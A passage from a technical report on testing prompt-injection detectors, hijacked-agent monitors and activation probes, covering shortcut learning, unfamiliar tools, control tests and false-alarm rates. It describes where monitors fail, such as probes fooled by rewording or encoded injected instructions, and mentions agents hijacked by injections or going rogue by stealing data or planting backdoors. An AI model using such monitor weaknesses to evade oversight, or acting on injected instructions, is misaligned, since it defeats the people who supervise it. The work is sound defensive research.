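| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

For Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B helped about as much as the real ones. But a request to classify by length lowered Llama's AUROC by 1.56 points. Qwen had less room to improve because its AUROC was already about 0.94.

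The labels did matter at a strict threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the request to classify inputs as malicious or benign raised average recall from 30.9% to 50.5% for Llama, from 17.8% to 42.0% for Gemma and from 30.2% to 34.7% for Qwen. The A or B version lowered Llama's recall by 8.4 points even though it raised the AUROC. Results on some datasets were much worse than the averages. On a dataset of password attacks, the Gemma probe with the full instruction had an AUROC of 0.916 but caught only 3.8% of the attacks at the same false-positive rate.

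David and Fomin do not claim to have closed the gap found in the earlier study, and they did not run a matching cross-validation to show how much of it remains. Their 13 datasets consist of chat prompts and leave out the earlier study's three collections of indirect injections, as well as the Enron e-mails, so it is unknown whether the instruction helps with documents and tool outputs.

### Released detectors on tool outputs

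Many agent developers download a detector, chosen by its published scores, instead of training one. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 such detectors on the material they would screen in an agent. This material came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both benchmarks include the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model to produce tool outputs known to be benign, then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it had changed.

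The third test set was BIPIA, an older benchmark of attacks in e-mails, tables and code. The table shows the share of its injections that five of the detectors caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of its benign examples.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
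| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

A developer who chose the detector that did best on BIPIA would miss almost every AgentDojo attack. Across all 15 detectors, Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only 15 detectors, these estimates are rough, and the agent benchmarks could still be moderately correlated.

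The training data explain some of these results. PIGuard was trained on 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Liu tested it only on attacks that were absent from that data, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of e-mail and table, so the 95.1% is closer to a random-split result. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of parts of a tool output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Training on an attack's text apparently did not help when the surrounding material was new. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no overlap between these benchmarks and the five training datasets that could be checked, but those datasets do contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

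False-positive rates were much more consistent between the two agent benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.67 at the detectors' default thresholds. But rates on ordinary text did not reliably predict rates on tool outputs. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of benign e-mails but 30.1% of benign tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% in τ-bench. An operator can measure the false-positive rate before deployment, without any attacks, by running the detector on routine outputs from the agent's own tools.

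### Agents with unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues trained most of their detectors on AgentDrift, which contains 12,536 synthetic runs written by a Llama model. Attackers hijack the agent in 5,536 runs. The others are 4,000 ordinary runs, 1,500 hard negatives (safe runs that resemble hijacked ones) and 1,500 failed attacks. The runs cover e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, each with its own tools (103 in total).

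The detectors differed mainly in what they could read:

- The summary regression uses only the ten summary features and ignores which tools the agent called.
- The tool-count regression adds the number of calls to each tool.
- The sequence network reads the names of the tools in order, along with the ten features.
- The step-embedding detector converts the text of each step, including the tool's output, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
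- The word detector is a regression on the words and word pairs in the full text.
- AlignmentCheck, the released prompt for a language-model judge, sees the user's request, the tool names and the arguments, but no tool outputs. The researchers ran it with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and trained neither on the benchmarks.

They measured unfamiliarity by tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test set whose tool also appears in the benign training runs. If 150 of 200 test calls use known tools, coverage is 75%. Zavrak had found a large drop in performance on new tasks, which involved different tools. New tasks in AgentDrift reduced performance only slightly, as described above, but coverage stayed at 100%. The researchers therefore reduced coverage directly by masking the names of randomly chosen tools at test time.

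With every tool known, the sequence network had an AUROC of 0.936, the tool-count regression 0.879 and the summary regression 0.830. Masking every tool reversed the order. The summary regression stayed at 0.830, while the tool-count regression fell to 0.787 and the sequence network to 0.674. The order changed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage. At 48%, the tool-count regression scored 0.825, so counting tools no longer gave it an advantage over the summary regression.

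The crossing happens because unknown tools give these detectors inputs unlike any in their training data. The tool-count regression adds a term for the tool counts to a term for the summary features. If all the tools are unknown, every count is zero, so the tool term is the same for every run and only the summary features can separate hijacked runs from safe ones. The weights on those features were fitted together with the tool counts, and on their own they rank runs less well than the weights of the summary regression.

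The constant tool part also causes false alarms. When the researchers held out whole domains, it multiplied the detector's estimated odds of an attack by a factor of between five and seven. The sequence network has a similar weakness. It represents every unknown tool by one special token that never occurs in the training runs, so the network never learns how to handle it. With thresholds set on the training data, masking all the tools raised the false-positive rate from 19.2% to 65.7% for the tool-count regression and from 4.5% to 73.7% for the sequence network.

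Dropout repairs much of this damage. The researchers replaced each tool name in the training runs with the unknown-tool token with a probability of 20%, so that the network learned to work without some of the names. This raised the network's AUROC with all tools masked from 0.674 to 0.794. Its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage, and it performed no worse with known tools. For the regression that uses tool counts, they added a copy of the training data with all those counts set to zero. It then ranked runs from unfamiliar domains almost exactly as the summary regression did. Dropout can't supply knowledge about unknown tools, however, and even with it the sequence network scored below the summary regression in all five held-out domains.

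Detectors that use text performed better on new domains because unfamiliar tool names are still made of words. AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.959 for the step-embedding detector and from 0.980 to 0.996 for the word detector. Despite its high AUROC, the step-embedding detector's threshold did not remain valid. In three domains its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and in the other two it caught only 34.5% and 62.0% of attacks.

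AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When the researchers held out groups of tasks in AgentDojo, the tool-count regression did not consistently perform worse than the summary regression. An operator can calculate tool coverage from ordinary logs, but the 50% crossing point may not apply to other agents.

### From one agent benchmark to another

In their hardest test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo runs by five language models. The test set contains 2,294 runs in which the attacker succeeded and 392 without an attack. Tool coverage was 7.5%. They also trained each detector on AgentDojo runs and tested it on other AgentDojo user tasks.

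| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained within AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Summary regression | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Tool-count regression | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.930 (not trained) | – |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.934 (not trained) | – |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. An AUROC near 0.5 could mean that a detector learned patterns from AgentDrift that don't hold in AgentDojo. It could also mean that the detector's input contains nothing that separates hijacked from safe runs in AgentDojo, in which case no training data would help. The within-target control in the second column helps tell these explanations apart.

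The researchers decided to attribute a detector's poor results to the transfer only if it scored at least 0.80 within AgentDojo and met other conditions. The sequence network, the step embeddings and the word detector met this standard. The summary regression did not, so part of its problem is that its ten features are weak even within AgentDojo. The tool-count regression fell short by 0.003, and the researchers call its result mixed.

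The control's result depends on how the tester groups the data. When training and test runs shared user tasks but had different attacker goals, the summary regression, the tool-count regression and the sequence network scored only between 0.645 and 0.719 within AgentDojo. The sequence network's score of 0.840 may therefore be partly due to attacker goals that were also in its training data.

A high score in the control doesn't show that a detector recognises hijacking either. Five fixed attack texts occur in 99.6% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and in none of the benign runs. A simple rule that searches for these texts has an AUROC of 0.998, so the word detector could reach its 0.996 without using any information about what the agent did. The texts also occur in 94.7% of the unsuccessful attacks, where the agent did not do what the attacker wanted.

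AgentDrift has a different shortcut. Each type of run was generated from a separate template, and the templates left traces in the wording. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74.2% of ordinary training runs and 4.6% of hijacked ones. Removing all digits barely changed the word detector's AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, which means many other words must carry the same information. A detector that relies on these traces won't find them in AgentDojo, whose runs come from real agent sessions.

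The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful hijack, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed. Adding 4,987 failed attacks to the test as safe cases was enough to raise the sequence network's AUROC from 0.513 to 0.645, because the network scored these runs lower than the benign ones.

AlignmentCheck could not use the fixed attack texts because it never sees tool outputs. It judges whether each action serves the user's request, which may be why it worked on both benchmarks. The result may overstate its performance somewhat, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it there. Even a detector that ranks runs well can raise mostly false alarms. With Llama and the released decision rule, AlignmentCheck flagged 17.3% of the benign AgentDojo runs, so most of its alarms would be false if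 only 2% of runs were hijacked.

On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Llama had an AUROC of 0.856, lower than every trained detector except the summary regression. A developer who compared the detectors only on that benchmark would have chosen the word detector and rejected AlignmentCheck, the one that also worked on AgentDojo.

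## Control tests that show what a detector responds to

The word detector in the previous section had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but did no better than chance on AgentDojo. Testing on a second benchmark can expose this kind of failure, but it doesn't show what the detector was responding to. To find out, a tester can change one thing at a time, such as the labels, the wording or the information the detector receives, and check whether the score changes as it should.

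Held-out examples can't show what a detector responds to, because they contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Suppose 90% of the attack e-mails in a dataset contain the word "urgent", and 5% of the safe ones do. A detector that looks only for this word will catch about 90% of the held-out attacks, with a false-positive rate of about 5% and an AUROC of about 0.925. A detector that recognised attacks could easily have the same figures.

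### Shuffled labels and random directions

The most basic control checks whether a probe has learned anything from its labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which the tester shuffles the training labels, retrains the probe and tests it on held-out cases with their correct labels. The number of examples in each class stays the same, but the labels no longer match the activations, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher over many shuffles, the procedure is faulty, perhaps because the tester picked the best layer using the test cases.

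A similar control replaces the trained probe with a random direction in the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, did this for six models. Random directions had an AUROC near 0.5 at every layer, compared with at least 0.7 for the trained probes. The small variation in the random directions' scores is more informative than their average. Random directions average 0.5 on any data, because each direction is as likely as its reverse, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8, for example, into 0.2.

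Random directions score higher when the tester can choose among settings. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) put 200 random directions through the same search over settings as their own probe and got an AUROC of 0.714. Their probe's AUROC of 0.952 should therefore be compared with 0.714 rather than the 0.5 expected by chance.

A detector that relies on a shortcut will pass both of these controls, because a shortcut is a real association between inputs and labels. *The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how well such a detector can do on familiar data. The paper's detector looks for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. It adds the sentence "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the input and measures the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence. For comparison, the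 researchers left out the sentence and used the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input.

| Version | Familiar attacks, 11 models | Unseen attacks, 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| With the added sentence | 0.954 to 0.999 | 0.946 to 0.994 |
| Without it | 0.954 to 0.998 | 0.557 to 0.903 |

The added sentence seems to make no difference on familiar attacks. The version without it had probably learned the wording of the training attacks, which is a real pattern in that dataset but helps little with new attacks.

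### Simple baselines

A tester can look for obvious shortcuts by training a deliberately crude detector on them. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used six features of an answer: the number of negations, whether it opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how varied the vocabulary is. Their classifier doesn't receive the question, so it can't check whether the answer is true. The researchers kept the true and false answers to each question in the same fold and tested the classifier on 14 benchmarks, five of which are shown in the table.

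| Benchmark | AUROC from six surface features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |
| PIQA | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, so a detector can do very well by responding to length. Benchmarks that reuse these examples can have the same problem. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the six features reach 0.971 on those.

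Negation matters most in TruthfulQA, where removing the negation count lowers the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.641. Namjoo and colleagues point out that the benchmark asks about common misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. Negation is therefore a reasonable clue here, but a detector that relies on it would do badly where the true answer is affirmative.

As a remedy, the researchers propose repeatedly removing the pair of answers that most strengthens the surface pattern and refitting the classifier until its AUROC falls to a set limit. They then put back any pairs that don't raise the AUROC above that limit. This left 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. The smaller set is balanced only for these six features, so a classifier that uses others might still find a shortcut.

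A high baseline is a fault in the dataset, because a high score on that dataset can't show whether a detector uses the shortcut. To pass this control, a detector has to do clearly better than the best simple baseline, so the result depends on which baselines the tester includes. Sadhu and colleagues decided in advance that their probe, which flags violations of written rules, had to beat the strongest of several baselines in at least 12 of 20 domains. It succeeded in 11, with an average AUROC of 0.952 against 0.925. In 14 domains, the strongest baseline was a sentiment detector fitted to film reviews. An earlier calculation had counted 13 successes, partly because it accidentally left out the sentiment detector.

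### Removing the decisive information

When the correct verdict depends on a specific piece of information, a detector should fail without it. For example, a company that keeps personal data for 400 days violates a rule that requires deletion within 90 days, but it may comply with a different rule. If a detector gives the same verdict regardless of the rule, it isn't checking compliance.

Sadhu and colleagues tested this on a dataset that pairs rules with cases from areas such as data protection, healthcare and finance. They removed the statement of each case's outcome, such as the fine imposed. They then changed or deleted the rule and refitted their probe, which uses activations from Llama-3.2-1B.

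| What the probe receives | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The case and the correct rule | 0.952 |
| The case and a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| The case alone | 0.955 |
| The rule alone | 0.563 |

The last row is a positive control, a change that should lower the score. It did, so the test can detect a loss of relevant information.

The results in the other rows could mean either that the probe can't use the rule or that the dataset doesn't require it because the cases already sound like violations. The second explanation is at least partly true, since a classifier that counts words scored 0.931 on the cases alone. Refitting the probe shows only whether the rule is needed to predict the labels. To learn whether a finished detector uses the rule, the tester has to keep the detector fixed and swap the rule.

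Latent Policy Guard is a model built to check text against rules supplied by the operator. Researchers took 182 violations it had flagged and replaced the violated rule in each with one that allowed the conduct. The model changed its verdict in only 7.1% of these cases, although it identified the applicable rule in the list 91% to 95% of the time. A correct citation is therefore not evidence that the verdict depends on the rule.

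A fairer test needs examples in which neither the rule alone nor the case alone reveals the label. Sadhu and colleagues first paired each case with one permissive and one prohibitive rule. A small neural network trained on activations scored 0.887, but it could have done so by recognising permissive rules, which always made the case compliant. The team therefore built a second test that pairs each of two rules with each of two cases.

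In one example, rule A lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Rule B swaps the two limits. The example has one dormant account of each type, and each holds $2,500.

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B | Compliant | Violation |

The full test has 200 sets of four examples. Each set combines two rules with two cases, so that every rule and every case appears once with each label. To get all four right, a detector has to find the type of account in the case, look up its limit in the rule and compare that limit with the amount in the case. Classifiers that count words score exactly 0.500 on the test, whether they receive the rule, the case or both.

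| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Small neural network on Llama-3.2-1B activations | 0.501 |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 |
| Best probe trained on the test's own examples (Qwen3-8B) | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge, answering with one token | 0.507 |
| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

The small neural network fell from 0.887 on the first test to 0.501 on the second, crossed test, so it had probably learned only whether a rule was permissive. The judge scored 0.849 on the crossed test, so the test can be solved. That score comes from 40 sampled sets, and the judge used much more computation than in the one-token version, so the result doesn't establish that a detector must reason step by step.

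A detector that fails the crossed test may still help pick out suspicious cases for a lawyer to review. It isn't suitable for blocking actions under a policy that varies between customers or over time, because its alarms would barely change with the policy.

### Matched pairs and rewording

The information that makes a request harmful is often spread over a few words, so a tester can't simply delete it. Instead, the tester can write pairs of requests that share a topic but call for different decisions. One might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

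For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) collected 450 such pairs. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand. The probes were trained on harmful requests from AdvBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca, two public datasets. Schwarz set each threshold at the score that 95 of 100 separate AdvBench requests exceeded, then applied it unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs.

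| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

With Llama, the probe would have blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. Yet the same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, a public dataset.

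Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. This isn't enough for a single threshold to work. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 12 and 11, and those about fraud score 8 and 7. The order is right in both pairs, but a threshold of 10 flags both malware requests and neither fraud request. When Schwarz reset the thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%.

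Other types of classifier trained on the same data flagged at most 21.4% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The activations do contain information that separates the pairs. Classifiers trained on activations from matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs for the three models tested. But a word-based classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, and adding activations did not measurably improve it. The language models that wrote the requests may have phrased harmful and legitimate ones differently, so high scores after training on the pairs could partly reflect a new shortcut. The failure of the original probes is stronger evidence than the high scores of the retrained classifiers.

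Testers can also change a harmful prompt just enough to make it harmless. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined probes that classified held-out malicious and benign prompts with over 98% accuracy. A simple classifier based on word counts scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the probes also relied on surface patterns, so the researchers tested this directly by altering the prompts.

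In one control test of probes that detect malicious prompts, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning. On the two datasets reported, the probes correctly accepted 21% to 37% of the harmless prompts before paraphrasing and 83% to 100% afterwards.

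Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious instructions. Paraphrasing alters many features at once, so the test doesn't identify which phrases mattered. The probes also responded to individual words and flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

The XSTest result is very different from Schwarz's, which could be because the two studies used different layers and classifiers and set their thresholds differently. Schwarz's probes show that a detector can pass a test that uses alarming words and still block nearly every legitimate request on a dangerous topic. A tester therefore needs hard negatives that resemble the safe work the system will do.

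### Meeting an attack and acting on it

An agent may read an injected instruction and ignore it. If a test compares hijacked runs only with runs that contain no attack, a detector can get a perfect score by recognising the injected text. It would then also raise alarms when the agent correctly ignores the instruction.

Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, separates exposure to an attack from the agent's unsafe action by dividing agent runs into three groups. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, 40 runs had no attack, 99 exposed the agent to an attack that it did not follow, and 141 included an unsafe tool call. Comparing the first and second groups tests whether a detector recognises exposure to an attack. Comparing the second and third groups tests whether it predicts the agent's action, provided that the detector uses only activations from before the tool call.

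Sinha first trained probes in the usual way, to separate unsafe runs from all other runs. The last column shows results for probes trained only on runs with an attack.

| Agent | Exposure, usual training | Action, usual training | Action, trained on attacked runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

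The Qwen probe with the usual training raised an alarm before each of the 141 unsafe actions. It also raised one in all 99 runs where the agent ignored the attack and in 18 of the 40 runs without an attack, so 117 of its 258 alarms were false. An operator who stopped the run at each alarm would have interrupted every run where the agent ignored the attack. A detector of exposure to injected text would suit an operator who wants to remove that text before the agent acts on it.

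The usual training had a different effect on Mistral, probably because most of the safe Mistral runs (313 of 353) contained an attack, which made exposure of little use for telling safe runs from unsafe ones. The same training procedure can therefore produce an exposure detector for one agent and an action detector for another, and a single AUROC for all runs would not show this difference.

Sinha changed both the training runs and the type of classifier in the last column, so only part of the improvement comes from the choice of runs. For Qwen, the new runs raised the original classifier's score from 0.672 to 0.763, and switching to logistic regression raised it to 0.853. The logistic regression score was 0.795 when all runs of a user task were kept in the same fold.

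Language-model judges can have the same weakness. When Sinha asked Qwen to rate the chance that its context contained an attack, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.985. The AUROC was only 0.615 when Qwen rated how likely it was to comply, even though it was predicting its own next action.

Lie detectors may likewise respond to an instruction to deceive rather than to the lie itself, as Kumar's tests with failed lies suggested. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a stricter control, in which researchers gave a model honest or deceptive instructions and then inserted answers that made no claim, so there was no lie to detect. The probes still distinguished the two kinds of instruction. When the model wrote its own answers, the probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers.

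### A text reader with the same information

A probe may predict an agent's action using only information that is visible in the text. To check this, a tester can train a text classifier on the same examples and give it everything the model had processed when the probe took its reading. In Sinha's experiment with Qwen, a word-based classifier predicted unsafe actions with an AUROC of 0.855, and the probe scored 0.853.

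The probe and the rule it is compared with also have to make their predictions at the same point in the run. Sinha labelled a run unsafe if the agent called a tool on a list of unsafe ones, so a rule that checks the tool's name is always right once the call is visible. Comparing that rule with a probe that reads activations two steps earlier would not show how useful the activations are.

Gao puts the earlier argument that activations add no information in principle into a formula. Let O be all the text the model has processed, A = f(O) the activations it computes from that text, and Y whether unsafe behaviour follows. Then:

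I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information A adds about Y once O is known. Because A = f(O), any probe h(A) is also a text detector, h(f(O)). The best possible text detector is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe, provided the text detector receives all of O.

Real text detectors perform far worse than the best possible one. Suppose an attacker writes an instruction in a simple code. A word-based classifier would need many examples to learn the code, because the encoded words are unfamiliar strings of letters. The language model may already have decoded the instruction, in which case a linear probe on the model's activations could learn to detect it from a few hundred examples. The probe has no information that isn't in the text, but it doesn't have to learn the code.

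Gao measured this practical benefit in four settings by comparing a text detector, a probe and a combination of both at the same moment.

| What the detector predicts | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.957 |
| Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.935 |
| Whether an AgentDojo agent will carry out an attack | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.799 |
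| Whether an agent will fail a task in business software | 0.850 | 0.874 | 0.871 |

In the first two settings, adding activations helped more at strict thresholds than the AUROC suggests. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, recall rose by 26.5 points for high-stakes messages and by 10.6 points for refusals. In the two agent settings, the difference between the combination and text alone could be due to chance.

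Differences in the quality of the text detectors probably explain some of this pattern. The detector for high-stakes messages used only words, while the other three also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. A stronger text detector might have narrowed the gap for high-stakes messages.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for probes. On recorded agent runs in which some steps were sabotage, its probe had a higher AUROC and higher recall at a 1% false-positive rate than every text monitor, for every agent tested. The researchers scored all the detectors on the same steps, which makes the comparison fairer. But the text monitors were prompted language models, while a probe learns from labelled examples. Some of the probe's lead may come from this training, so a text classifier trained on the same steps would be a better comparison.

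A probe may beat a trained text classifier only because a large language model has processed the text. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) proposes a control for this. The researchers copy a whole conversation, word for word, into a single user message, with tags marking who wrote each part. They run the model on this message and train a second probe on the new activations. Both probes are based on the same text, but only the first uses the computations the model performed while acting. If the two do equally well, an operator could get the same result by having a separate model process the transcript.

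Detectors that perform equally well on familiar data may perform differently on new data. Sinha took the detectors trained on attacked Qwen runs and tested them on four new attack templates. The word-based classifier scored 0.794, the logistic probe 0.572, and a simpler probe 0.756. On a new set of travel tasks, the simpler probe did best, scoring 0.837 against 0.717 for the word-based classifier, but only 15 of those runs were unsafe.

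A probe that only matches a text detector can still be worth using if it needs less computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes use far less computation than language-model monitors, and suggests using them to select cases for a more thorough check. The paper does not establish whether any dangerous state can be detected only from activations.

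## False alarms, rare events and the alarm threshold

A detector that responds to the right behaviour can still raise so many false alarms that nobody can act on its output. The share of its alarms that are false depends on how rare unsafe behaviour is among the cases it scores and on where the operator sets the threshold.

### Precision when unsafe cases are rare

Suppose a detector scores N cases, and a share π of them is unsafe. It flags πN × TPR unsafe cases and (1 − π)N × FPR safe ones, where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

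precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Abbasi and colleagues applied this formula to their detectors of hijacked agents. On AgentDrift, the regression on tool counts and summary features had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold it caught 77.1% of hijacked runs and flagged 19.2% of safe ones. If 2% of runs are hijacked, then:

precision = 0.02 × 0.771 / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.0154 / 0.2036 = 0.076

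Out of 1,000 runs, 20 are hijacked and the detector catches about 15 of them. It also flags 188 safe runs, so there are about 12 false alarms for every correct one. If each review takes five minutes, a reviewer spends 17 hours finding those 15 runs.

The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to other levels of prevalence.

| Share of runs hijacked | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
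|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 12 |
| 1% | 3.9% | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 249 |

About half the runs in the AgentDrift test are hijacked, so a developer who calculated precision directly from the test set would get 80%. The AUROC is 0.879 in every row because it doesn't depend on prevalence.

Dividing correct alarms by false ones shows how good a detector has to be:

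correct alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

At 2% prevalence, π / (1 − π) is 1/49, so the true-positive rate must be 49 times the false-positive rate for half the alarms to be correct. The regression's true-positive rate is only four times its false-positive rate. With a recall of 77.1%, it would need a false-positive rate of at most 1.6%, and even a detector that caught every hijacked run would need one of at most 2.0%.

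Accepting lower recall can therefore improve precision greatly. The sequence network caught 68.2% of hijacked runs but flagged only 4.5% of safe ones, so its precision at 2% prevalence was 24%.

The formula assumes that both rates stay the same when prevalence changes. This is reasonable if hijacked and safe runs in use look like those in the test and only their proportions differ. A tester could instead discard hijacked runs until they make up 2% of the test set, but with 825 safe runs this would leave only 17 of the 831 hijacked runs. Abbasi and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their study, and the margin of error on their summary of precision was about two and a half times as wide as with the formula.

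A very low false-positive rate is also hard to measure. The word detector flagged none of the 825 safe runs, which suggests a precision of 100%, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If 2% of runs were unsafe, its precision could then be as low as 77%.

### The mix of safe cases

A detector's false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of safe case, so it depends on how many of each kind the tester includes. The regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary AgentDrift runs and 38.7% of hard negatives. Hard negatives make up 27% of the safe test runs, so the overall rate is 19.2%.

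With recall and prevalence unchanged, the choice of safe runs alone changes precision by a factor of three:

| Safe runs in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 0.117 | 7.5 |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 0.076 | 12 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 | 25 |

An operator whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work, such as bulk deletions or transfers to new recipients, may be closer to the last row than the first. The regression also flagged 21.8% of runs in which an attack failed. Whether these are false alarms depends on whether the operator wants to be alerted to failed attempts.

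Changing the benchmark can have an even larger effect. At 2% prevalence, AlignmentCheck with Claude and the released decision rule has a precision of 0.320 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift. Recall is almost the same on both, so the difference comes from the false-positive rate, which is 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift.

### Two benchmarks at about 8% prevalence

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of coding agents that go rogue, for example by stealing data or installing a hidden backdoor. In its large test set, 639 of 7,935 runs (8.1%) are rogue. The paper measured recall and false-positive rates on a separate set of 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, then used the formula to estimate what precision would be if 8.1% of runs were rogue.

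| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, balanced set | Precision at 8.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.53 | 0.089 |

An alarm from the pattern rules gives almost no information about a run, because the rules' precision is close to the 0.081 expected from flagging runs at random.

The judge's projected precision of 0.60 is uncertain because it relies on a false-positive rate estimated from six alarms on 108 clean runs. The 95% interval for that rate is about 2.6% to 11.6%, which alone means precision could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.77. The clean runs in the small set are also matched to rogue runs on the same tasks, while most safe runs in the large set are unrelated to any rogue run. If unrelated runs are easier to recognise as safe, the judge would do better than projected.

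*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a harder task because the monitor sees only the harmless-looking steps before any unethical act. Half of its 1,000 step-by-step plans end in such an act. The researchers calculated precision at a prevalence of 8%, based on the share of malicious queries among real user queries. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

On the balanced data, Gemma3-27B had a higher average F1 than GPT-5.4, at 0.839 against 0.815. At 8% prevalence, Gemma's precision was only 0.349, so about two in three of its alarms would be false. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 1.000 but missed 30.8% of the plans that ended badly, while Gemma missed 13.9%. In this study, a monitor counts as informative if it misses at most 25% of unsafe plans and has a precision of at least 0.70. None of the seven models in the main comparison met both conditions.

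The two benchmarks use nearly the same prevalence, but their results don't show which monitor is better, because the judge in the first benchmark is shown the violation itself, while a monitor in *PreAct-Bench* has to predict it.

### Setting a threshold on a calibration set

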